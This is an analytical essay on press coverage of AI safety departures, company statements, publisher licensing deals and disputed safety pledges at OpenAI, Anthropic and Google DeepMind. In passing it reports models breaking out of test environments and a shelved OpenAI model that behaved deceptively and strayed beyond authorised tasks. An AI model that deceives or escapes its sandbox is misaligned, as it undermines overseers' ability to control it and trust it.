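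*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026), published on the conservative site PJ Media, had used the same word five days earlier. Two days before Sacks's remark, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Three allies repeating an accusation are no more independent than three researchers from one lab, so their agreement should be discounted in the same way.

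Lambert also suspected that Coxon had asked allies to share the post, but he saw "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He thought such requests might have reached prominent politicians, and that others had simply taken up an issue that was gaining attention. He and Sacks could therefore agree that Coxon planned his announcement. They disagree about whether someone else was directing Coxon, and neither the exclusive nor his reported use of a publicity firm is evidence that someone was.

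### Warnings that help the company

Some critics on the left also suspect a commercial plan. In her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Sacks fears that the same warnings will bring too much regulation, whereas Lennard thinks they help the industry avoid scrutiny.

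Alexander called these theories "clearly false". He argued that many company leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies, some before they worked in the industry. Sam Altman, for example, said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*.

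An early warning is good evidence that an executive believes it, but it doesn't show that he keeps repeating it for the same reason, or that his company's lobbying is disinterested. Gizmodo described the warnings as both a sales tactic and an earnest prediction. The two are compatible, and a warning that is useful to a company can also be true.

Readers can learn less from a company's warning if the company profits from sounding dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. A reader who began at 50% should move only to 53%. The warning would be very weak evidence, but it would not make the danger any less likely. Reporters who suspect a sales tactic should therefore look for better evidence of the danger, such as test results or the views of researchers outside the company.

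Coxon's case is different because he gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, as Axios reported.

### Chris Lehane and the consequences of alarm

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, made a different complaint five months before Coxon resigned. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported the interview a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto in which the suspect warned that AI would cause human extinction.

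Lehane was discussing public rhetoric in general, not news coverage of resignations. He criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity, but he also mocked people who promised that everyone would soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home. He thought AI companies should explain the technology's benefits better.

Sacks's warning about consequences has some support. Weiss-Blatt described how a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI abandoned its commitment to non-violence in November 2025. The group feared that he might attack AI workers, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The co-founder had said that OpenAI was going to kill everyone on Earth and that this justified almost any action. Sacks's theory about the wealthy donors who fund much of the movement does not explain this case, because Stop AI was a small volunteer group without such donors.

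But violence has also followed more ordinary grievances about AI. Angelo mentions a gunman who fired 13 bullets into an Indiana councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers". The councilman had supported a data centre. It is also unclear whether news reports influenced the man accused of attacking Altman's home. A Substack account in his name had discussed a book about superintelligence, and AI executives had been making similar predictions for years.

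If alarm can lead to violence, reporters have a reason not to overstate how certain a prediction is. Someone who hears that AI "will" kill everyone may draw more extreme conclusions than someone who hears that one researcher puts the chance above 10%. The risk of violence is not a reason to leave out the researcher's estimate, since the danger from AI could be real.

### What the other side spends

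Both sides pay to shape opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and, according to its website, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

The Berkeley quota is better evidence of paid messaging than anything in the Tarbell dispute, because it required creators to cover a subject. But payment did not determine their opinions. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a sponsored video with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

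On the industry's side, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These groups want to limit restrictions on AI and call people who campaign on its safety "doomers". Sacks has also started a super PAC, so he was raising money to influence public opinion while accusing others of buying it. That doesn't make his accusation false, just as Moskovitz's money doesn't make Tarbell's stories false.

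The Pulitzer Center, which itself funds journalism, notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI support journalism projects, in addition to the contracts publishers sign with AI companies. It also cites reporting that The Washington Post, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, published unsigned editorials in favour of more data centres.

OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology. Semafor reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and Lehane said the agreement included a commitment to editorial independence. TBPN reports to Lehane but keeps control of its guests and programming. The Decoder argued that an outlet that answers to a company's communications department cannot be independent, because the company pays the salaries and can replace the staff.

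Critics who distrust Tarbell's promise of independence should distrust OpenAI's at least as much. A fellow who annoys Tarbell's donors still works for editors at NBC or Bloomberg, who do not work for those donors. The presenters of TBPN have no such protection if they annoy OpenAI.

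## Whether reporters depended too much on companies

OpenAI owns the talk show TBPN and can replace its presenters, but it can't replace reporters at CNN or The Wall Street Journal. Critics who think those reporters still depend too much on AI companies have four concerns. Reporters may repeat a company's statement as if it explained what happened. They may soften a story because they need interviews and early briefings. They rely on what companies choose to publish about their own models. And their employers earn money from AI companies, which could make an editor hesitate to publish a damaging story.

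Readers can check a misleading statement in print against other records. It is much harder to prove that fear of losing an interview or a contract affected coverage, because the effect would mostly be stories that nobody wrote.

### Anthropic's statement about Mrinank Sharma

Several outlets overstated Mrinank Sharma's role when he left Anthropic in February 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* gave him too grand a title in its headline, although the article correctly said he led the safeguards research team. Notebookcheck's *The world is in peril* made the same mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* got the title right but described his team as the group responsible for keeping AI models safe.

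Anthropic corrected the title in a statement to CNN, which paraphrased it as saying that Sharma was "not the head of safety nor was he in charge of broader safeguards". The correction was accurate. On the page introducing its Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic named Sharma as the leader of a group of ten and listed research topics such as resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. It described a separate, larger Safeguards organisation that built safety mechanisms into products and maintained the rules for users. Anthropic wrote that page too, but it was recruiting for the team at the time and had no reason to make Sharma's job sound small.

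The correction mattered because a head of safety would know far more about a company's decisions than the leader of ten researchers. But the reply that CNN reported was about Sharma's rank and did not answer his written complaint of constant pressure within Anthropic to set aside what mattered most. His work also went beyond research. In the letter, which Gizmodo quoted, he said he had helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production.

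CNN had already described his job correctly, so its readers did not need the correction. They would have learned more from a sentence saying that Anthropic had not addressed the pressure he described.

### OpenAI's account of the mission alignment team

The same week, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

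The team's name makes the closure easy to misread, because AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created this team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* described the job as helping employees and the public understand that mission. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* said the team was also supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it.

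Other reporters made the team sound like a safety laboratory. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) also dated the closure to the Wednesday when the news came out, although Platformer, its cited source, had said it happened in recent weeks. The article connected the closure to the end of the Superalignment team in 2024. That team did technical research on controlling AI, so the comparison holds only if the mission alignment team did similar work.

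OpenAI did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment. In July, the Chinese business outlet Yicai paraphrased the company's explanation that the staff still did similar alignment work (吕, 2026, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*). Platformer's account supports part of this, as it reported that the seven employees had moved to other teams rather than lost their jobs.

It is much less clear whether their work was still "similar". If "alignment" referred to the company's mission, OpenAI was saying that people scattered across several departments still explained the mission or checked whether the company followed it. If it referred to AI models, OpenAI was describing research that may never have been the team's main job. A reporter could have settled this by asking where each of the seven had gone and what they were working on.

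吕 did challenge the explanation. 吕 called Achiam's new post nominal and said that he had lost the power to review products before release, and that safety staff had moved from an independent team into the business units. If Achiam had held that power, the closure would have been a serious loss of oversight, but such a power goes well beyond the duties that the other outlets described, and 吕 named no source for it. OpenAI's statement was therefore accurate about the transfers, but what it said about the work remains unproven.

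Achiam announced in July that he was leaving OpenAI after almost nine years. He said he had no specific reason for leaving and that he could now pursue the same mission outside a leading lab. 吕 still presented him as typical of the exodus of safety staff. The new post had lasted about five months, which fits the suspicion that it was nominal, but people also leave real jobs after five months.

### When a company and a former employee contradict each other

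CNN's story contained a third company statement, which neither readers nor reporters could easily check. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It also said her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

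CNN printed both accounts of her dismissal, but introduced them as an example of the tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue. That introduction implies that her disagreement over adult mode contributed to her dismissal, which OpenAI denied. A denial further down the page does little to offset this. An article that opened with the discrimination charge and left the dispute over adult mode until the end would have the same problem in reverse.

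### What access costs

The technology journalist Steven Levy has described the value of access to companies and how quickly reporters can lose it. He spent time with Mark Zuckerberg while writing a book about Facebook. Levy told the Columbia Journalism Review in May 2025 that the company said afterwards he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". He had not interviewed Zuckerberg in the five years since.

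Levy did not think Zuckerberg was punishing him, since the two had exchanged friendly messages after the book came out. He thought Zuckerberg no longer needed journalists who ask hard questions, because he could reach the public through podcasters who would not press him. OpenAI has gone further by buying TBPN. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don't Apply. We're Not a Typical Company* (2026) quotes Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, as saying at the time that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". As it becomes easier for companies to bypass reporters, interviews become more valuable to newsrooms and reporters have more to lose.

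AI companies were still giving Levy access. He had sat in on meetings at Anthropic and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. He said that these companies wanted people to hear their stories and that his reputation for fairness helped. A company that picks reporters this way can shape coverage without asking for changes, because sceptical reporters don't get access.

Levy said he gives a company a "fair hearing" in return for access, but he also speaks to its critics. For a profile of Microsoft, he requested interviews about alleged anticompetitive behaviour that regulators were examining. He argued that even a sympathetic profile helps critics because it puts a company's claims on the record for them to quote later. This is a good defence of interviews in general, but it works less well for background briefings, in which a company can shape a story without leaving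 a statement that anyone can hold it to.

Karen Hao's relations with OpenAI were much worse. In 2019 she spent three days there to write the first major profile of the company, for MIT Technology Review. In Cadwalladr (2026), *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, she recalls that staff tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could meet. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that after the profile appeared, the company refused to speak to her for three years, and that it later withdrew an invitation to interview employees for her book, *Empire of AI*.

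The book shows how much a reporter can do without official access. According to Deck, Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and used company memos and Slack messages. She told Cadwalladr that being shut out had forced her to learn to report this way early, and that mentors had advised her to look for other ways to get information.

Hao's experience shows that OpenAI penalised one critical reporter, but not that other reporters softened their stories to avoid the same treatment. She said such bargaining was still "hugely" common because financially struggling publications need scoops to bring in readers and subscribers, and companies exploit that.

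Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose a company gives a newspaper two exclusives a year, each of which attracts 100,000 readers. A critical story would attract 200,000 readers but raise the chance of a three-year ban from exclusives from 10% to 60%. The newspaper would lose 600,000 readers in a ban, so the story would add an expected loss of 300,000, and an editor who cared only about readership would drop it. But if a reputation for independence attracted leaks that won back half the lost readers, the added expected loss would fall to 150,000 and the story would be worth running. Hao's book suggests that such leaks can be substantial, at least for a reporter with the time to cultivate dozens of sources.

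Reporters may also have a personal reason to stay on good terms with technology companies. Hao told the Global Investigative Journalism Network in *'Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell'* that many of her colleagues had left journalism for these companies' communications teams. Reporters who expect to apply for such jobs have little to gain from angering potential employers.

### Relying on what companies publish

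Outsiders learn most of what they know about a new AI model from the company that made it. Reporters therefore risk repeating a figure without asking how the company arrived at it.

Loewinger's *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, made for the public radio programme On the Media in May 2024, collected examples of reporting that fed AI hype. In one, news reports said OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The journalist Julia Angwin told Loewinger that OpenAI had compared the model with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed before. A researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared the same score with a stronger group and put the model in the 48th percentile. Angwin noted that the correction came about a year after the claim, when few readers were still paying attention.

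In April 2023 the television programme 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google AI program had adapted to the language of Bangladesh without training in it. Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired, pointed out that the training data included Bengali text, according to Google's public documents. The programme mistakenly relied on what the company told it on camera instead of what the company had already published.

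Some company documents are more reliable than others. A result that flatters a new product deserves the most doubt, because the company chose the test, the comparison and the day of release. A page written before a dispute began, like Anthropic's description of Sharma's team, is better evidence, and so is an admission that embarrasses the company. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments, reporters had good reason to believe the incidents had happened, but less reason to trust the companies' accounts of how serious the incidents were or whether there had been others.

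Reporters also need outside evidence to judge companies' promises. Sam Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent serious harm. A month later, Loewinger noted, Time revealed that the company had privately lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. Paris Marx, a podcaster critical of the industry, told Loewinger that admiring coverage had helped Altman persuade European officials. That is possible, but Marx offered no evidence that the coverage, rather than the lobbying itself, had influenced them.

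### Publishers with AI contracts

Many of the outlets that reported on safety departures belong to publishers that license their articles to AI companies. A typical contract lets the company use the articles to answer questions in its chatbot, with links to them, and sometimes to train its models.

The table lists some of the main agreements. The dates and terms come mostly from trade publications and others that cover the media: CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*, Digiday's *The evolution of AI content licensing deals* and Briefly's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. The latest entries are from Everything-PR's *AI Licensing Tracker*.

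| Date | Publisher | AI company | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Financial Times | OpenAI | Undisclosed; includes training |
| Spring 2024 | Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | |
| Spring 2024 | Axel Springer | Microsoft | |
| May 2024 | News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| 29 May 2024 | The Atlantic | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| 29 May 2024 | Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
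| 15 January 2025 | Axios | OpenAI | Three years; money for four local newsrooms |
| January 2025 | Associated Press | Google | |
| April 2025 | The Washington Post | OpenAI | Summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT |
| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | |
| May 2025 | Le Monde, which already had an OpenAI contract | Perplexity | No training of models |
| May 2026 | Folha de S.Paulo | OpenAI | Ended the newspaper's lawsuit |
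| November 2026 | Associated Press | Anthropic | Reported, not announced |

Everything-PR counted more than 40 such deals and found that OpenAI had signed the most of any AI company. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* cites an observation that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. If so, its partners include many of the newsrooms best able to investigate it.

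Publishers that sue AI companies also have interests that could affect their coverage. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, so a critic could suspect it of welcoming bad news about OpenAI as easily as suspect The Wall Street Journal of avoiding it. Everything-PR lists News Corp, The New York Times and CNN among the publishers that license their work to one AI company and sue another.

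Several outlets have published damaging reports about OpenAI while their owners were receiving money from the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. That month, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a "spate of departures" from the company's safety and alignment teams, including that of Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. The Wall Street Journal first reported Beiermeister's firing, and The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay.

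Vox is the most striking case. It published its reports on OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 and 22 May 2024, and Vox Media announced its contract with OpenAI on 29 May, so the two companies were presumably negotiating while Vox was publishing.

Writers at the same companies also criticised the contracts. GZERO Media reported that Damon Beres of The Atlantic called his employer's agreement a "devil's bargain". Bryan Walsh of Vox compared it to publishers' earlier hopes for traffic from Facebook, which were disappointed.

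These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that a contract silences a newsroom. They can't rule out a milder effect, because such a list wouldn't show whether editors dropped or toned down other stories.

The studies of publishers' licensing contracts with AI companies do not measure the contracts' effect on coverage. *Journalism Zero* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, draws on interviews about publishers' relations with AI companies with 34 people, most of them news executives and newsroom specialists. Their views of licensing ran from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money", but the report does not examine articles. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with OpenAI contracts 48% more often than pages from other publishers. If the contracts caused the extra citations,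 OpenAI can offer publishers readers as well as money, which would strengthen their ties to the company. But if OpenAI tends to sign the largest publishers, ChatGPT might have cited them more often anyway.

A proper test would compare changes in coverage at publishers that signed contracts with AI companies with changes over the same period at similar publishers that did not. As an invented example, suppose a newspaper repeated OpenAI's claims unchallenged in 30% of its stories about the company before signing and 40% afterwards. If the rate at comparable newspapers without a contract rose from 30% to 38%, the contract would account for only two of the ten points. Researchers could also compare a newspaper's coverage of OpenAI, which pays it, with its coverage of Anthropic, which does not.

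The nearest documented case involves a newspaper's owner rather than a contract. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that The Washington Post's pieces in favour of data centres often failed to disclose clearly that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, a leading data centre operator. Most were opinion pieces, so they are weak evidence about news reporting on resignations, but they show that a newspaper can leave out a tie its readers would want to know about.

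Individual writers are sometimes more open about possible conflicts of interest. Platformer's report on the mission alignment team opened by disclosing that its writer's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Readers could then ask whether the writer had an interest in making OpenAI look bad. The central facts did not depend on the writer, though, because Achiam confirmed his new role in a blog post. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He told CJR that he had not voted on the lawsuit because he writes about those companies.

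### Asking for comment, and reporting from leaks

Reporters can fairly answer the complaint that they quote companies too much by pointing to their duty to ask the accused for a reply before publishing an accusation. Hao, who has more reason than most to distrust OpenAI, said it was a mistake not to do this properly early on. She recommends a thorough "no surprises" email telling the subject of a story what the reporter plans to publish, because it "strengthens your reporting".

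*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the Financial Times' account on 17 August 2026. OpenAI then disputed that account, saying the team still existed. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*, under a headline about what had changed and what was in dispute. The page's browser title still states without qualification that OpenAI "split up" the team.

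Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can move most of a team's members elsewhere and keep the team's name. A reporter would have to ask how many people remained on the team and who now decided whether a model was too dangerous to release. Without OpenAI's reply, readers would not have known that these questions needed asking.

A reporter who asks a company for a reply does not have to present it as the explanation, however. The reporter should also tell readers when a company has refused to engage. NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025) told listeners that Altman had not given Hao an interview and that OpenAI had not answered NPR's own request for comment.

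Reporters also published much damaging information against the companies' wishes, which counts against the criticism that the press simply passes on company statements. Vox worked from internal documents and Hao from memos. Platformer reported the closure of OpenAI's mission alignment team before the company announced it.

In late September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The newspaper said the model behaved more deceptively and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Her confirmation made the report much stronger, but it also suited OpenAI, which could present holding back an unsafe model as proof that its safeguards work. Reporters could fairly print that interpretation, but they needed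 to add that a model with those faults had come within weeks of its planned release.

When a story is based on a leak, readers cannot judge what the unnamed source was in a position to know or hoped to gain, so they have to rely on the reporter to do so. The source also chooses which documents to hand over. Reporters can reduce the risk of a selective leak by seeking the remaining documents and asking the company what is missing, which is another reason to send the email that Hao recommends.

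### Depending on the person who leaves

A newspaper depends on a departing employee for an exclusive much as it depends on a company for one. In both cases the source chooses the outlet and the day, and can take the story elsewhere if the reporter seems hostile. When Jacob Coxon gave his story to The Wall Street Journal, the newspaper had a reason not to dwell on facts that made him less impressive, such as his having worked at Anthropic for only four months.

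A company can grant or refuse interviews for years, so a reporter may hold back now to protect access for later stories. Most employees who leave have only one resignation to announce, so once a newspaper has published that story, it has little to fear from them and can examine their background as freely as anyone else's.

Some former employees do become lasting sources. Daniel Kokotajlo has spoken to reporters repeatedly since leaving OpenAI, and a reporter who wants to interview him again has a reason to stay on good terms with him. People who are thinking of resigning can also see how a reporter treated the last person who did, so a reputation for sympathy can lead the next one to contact that reporter, just as Levy's reputation for fairness helped him get access to Anthropic.

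Former employees have even more control when they write the article themselves, as Zoë Hitzig did in The New York Times and Robinson did in The Atlantic. An editor can check facts and demand changes, but a guest essay normally includes no reply from the company and no second opinion. Readers do know they are getting one person's argument, which may be less clear in a news story that relies just as heavily on one person. The Times was suing OpenAI when it published Hitzig's criticism of the company, and The Atlantic was licensing its articles to OpenAI when it published Robinson's. Those ties may have had some influence, but they did not stop either essay from being published.

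## Where reports of broken promises went wrong

Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson could argue from their own experience. A reporter who writes that a company broke a promise has to establish what the company undertook to do and what it then did. The word "broken" can hide four different situations:

- Not kept: the company made a clear promise and did not do what it had said.
- Changed: the company openly withdrew or rewrote the promise.
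- Too vague: the company's words were so loose that nobody could tell whether it had kept them.
- Never made: someone else, such as a politician or a reporter, credited the company with a promise it had not given.

Reporters usually need documents or witnesses from inside a company to show that it did not keep a clear promise, but they need only the old and new texts to show that it changed one.

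Some critics say reporters call a promise broken when the company had openly changed it or had never made it. Others say reporters announce a promise but never check whether the company kept it, so the company gets credit either way.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, and it was for the problem as a whole, not only for the team. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

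Early coverage mostly did not question the pledge. The South China Morning Post repeated it in nearly the same words. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, was deeply sceptical of the team's research plan but still called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment".

Two podcasters asked better questions within weeks. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked why OpenAI had chosen 20%. Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team, wanted a figure large enough to show that the company was serious but small enough that it could still build leading models. He said the total included computing power that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

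Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduced his interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project 20% of its computational resources. He left out the cut-off date, which matters because AI companies keep buying chips. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable AI by much more than its spending on alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would multiply several times. He also said the computing power was "not necessarily for this particular team". These answers settled how large the pledge was, but not when OpenAI would have to deliver it.

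On 14 December 2023, the team published its first research paper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported that the team "will have access to" 20% of the computing power secured to date. The article presented this as fact and did not say how much the team had received in the five months since the announcement.

On 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told him that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests, although it was using far less than the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

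### What reporters could have checked in between

Almost eleven months passed between the pledge and Kahn's report. When the December paper came out, reporters had an obvious chance to ask OpenAI how much computing power the team had used, whether other teams' work counted towards the 20%, and whether the company had set a yearly target.

They could also have asked who was protecting the team's budget. Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, had voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever no longer helped direct the team after that month, and that he had been the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. In December, SiliconANGLE named him as a founding leader without mentioning the crisis.

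Staff were unlikely to volunteer the answer. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. He published four days after Leike's public complaint about computing power and Vox's first report on OpenAI's exit agreements. A reporter who asked the same questions in December might have got no answers.

Even so, SiliconANGLE could have written that OpenAI *had promised* the team 20% and had not said how much it had delivered. It could have done so without an inside source, and readers would have known that nobody outside the company had checked.

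### Was the pledge broken or just vague?

Kahn's report shows that even a well-sourced case can be hard to classify. One of his sources said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and listed three possible meanings of the promise, each of which would have required a different amount in the first year.

| What the pledge might have meant | Share of the July 2023 computing power due in the first year | Does "nothing close to 20%" show a breach? |
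|---|---|---|
| 20% in every one of the four years | 20% | Yes |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Not without the actual figure |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1% or 2% | Not without the actual figure |

Kahn did not report how much the team had received. If the team had received 4%, OpenAI was far short of one version of its promise, slightly short of another and ahead of the third.

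OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, with more than three years of the pledge left, which makes the generous interpretations harder to believe. The company could still have kept the pledge without the team, since it had promised the computing power to the problem. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by stressing tests of models already in development, and Kahn took this as a move away from theoretical work on controlling future ones. Altman and Brockman did not say whether the pledge still stood.

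Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and reporters can reasonably apply a similar rule to a company that wins praise for a vague promise. Kahn's headline that OpenAI "never delivered, sources say" was fair once the company had closed the team and declined to defend itself, and his article told readers about the missing definition. It would have been safer to write that the team never got near the promised 20%, which would be true whichever version of the promise OpenAI had meant.

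### Early access for the UK's AI Safety Institute

In spring 2024, Politico reported that several AI companies had not let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine theirs before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic AI risks, repeated this in its newsletter. Its account contains two separate claims: that the companies had promised access, and that they had not given it.

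Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* reported that Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. In their replies, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Meta's spokesperson did not dispute the lack of access. Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and the spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules.

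The promise is much harder to find. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said at London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "committed to give early or priority access" to models for safety research. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, asked all three companies how this would work. Only Anthropic answered, saying that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating, but it gave no terms. Sunak's phrase left unclear whether "early" meant before public release, and his list did not include Meta.

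A larger group of companies met government leaders at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official summary of the session, states that the companies had "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and AI developers together. It also states that tests should take place before and after release. The government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, was firmer, stating that countries and companies "agree a plan" with a role for governments in testing.

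News reports varied in the same way. The Philippine news site Rappler wrote that governments and companies had agreed "on the principle" that developers' models should undergo assessment before and after release. Axios' headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), called this a commitment. The strongest of these claims came the following spring in the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #34*, which reported, in what appears to be its original wording, that leading labs had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" with the institute.

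A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the newsletter also appeared, objected that they had not seen a good source for the commitment. They suspected that Politico had invented it or that people had exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, but acknowledged that they had not heard anyone at a lab deny it.

The newsletter's author defended the claim with three pieces of evidence. Sunak had announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. The government's press release supported his account. And when reporters asked the companies why they had not given access, they did not deny having agreed to it. The author concluded that there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement and that the labs had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to say they had "violated specific concrete commitments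 released in writing".

A commenter then suggested that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". The author accepted that, if so, the companies had not violated it. The Center for AI Safety rewrote its opening paragraph to attribute the commitment to Sunak's announcement and to say that Politico's reporting "suggests" it fell through. The heading above it still says that AI labs failed to uphold their safety commitments.

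The companies' silence is the best argument that they had promised something, but it is weak evidence. A company that had never agreed might still avoid contradicting a prime minister in public, especially while negotiating with his officials, and would have little reason to draw attention to how vague the summit's outcome was. But a company that lets the public believe in a promise benefits from that belief, and people can fairly blame it for not correcting them.

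Based on the available documents, the case therefore falls somewhere between "too vague" and "never made". They would support a headline such as "AI labs have not given UK the early access Sunak announced", which reports the missing access without saying who promised it. This headline is also more useful because it gives readers reason to question the government as well as the labs. Sunak had an interest in presenting his summit as a success, and reporters could have asked his office in November 2023 to publish what the companies had agreed.

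Access later improved. The think tank CEPA wrote in 2026 that the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had shared models with it before release.

A written pledge makes an accusation easier to test, but people can still dispute what its words mean. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late safety report for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had signed public safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. According to Fortune (2025), the lawmakers' letter asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model. Without such a definition, a company can call a public release a trial and postpone its obligations. Earlier that year, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", though "frontier" was also undefined.

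### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's case is different because the company published both the promise and its removal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. PC Gamer quoted the original sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

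Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Readers could easily have missed this in the company's announcement, because the opening paragraphs of Anthropic (2026) didn't mention the pause. They described an update that would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Reporters who put the pause in their headlines were more informative than the company.

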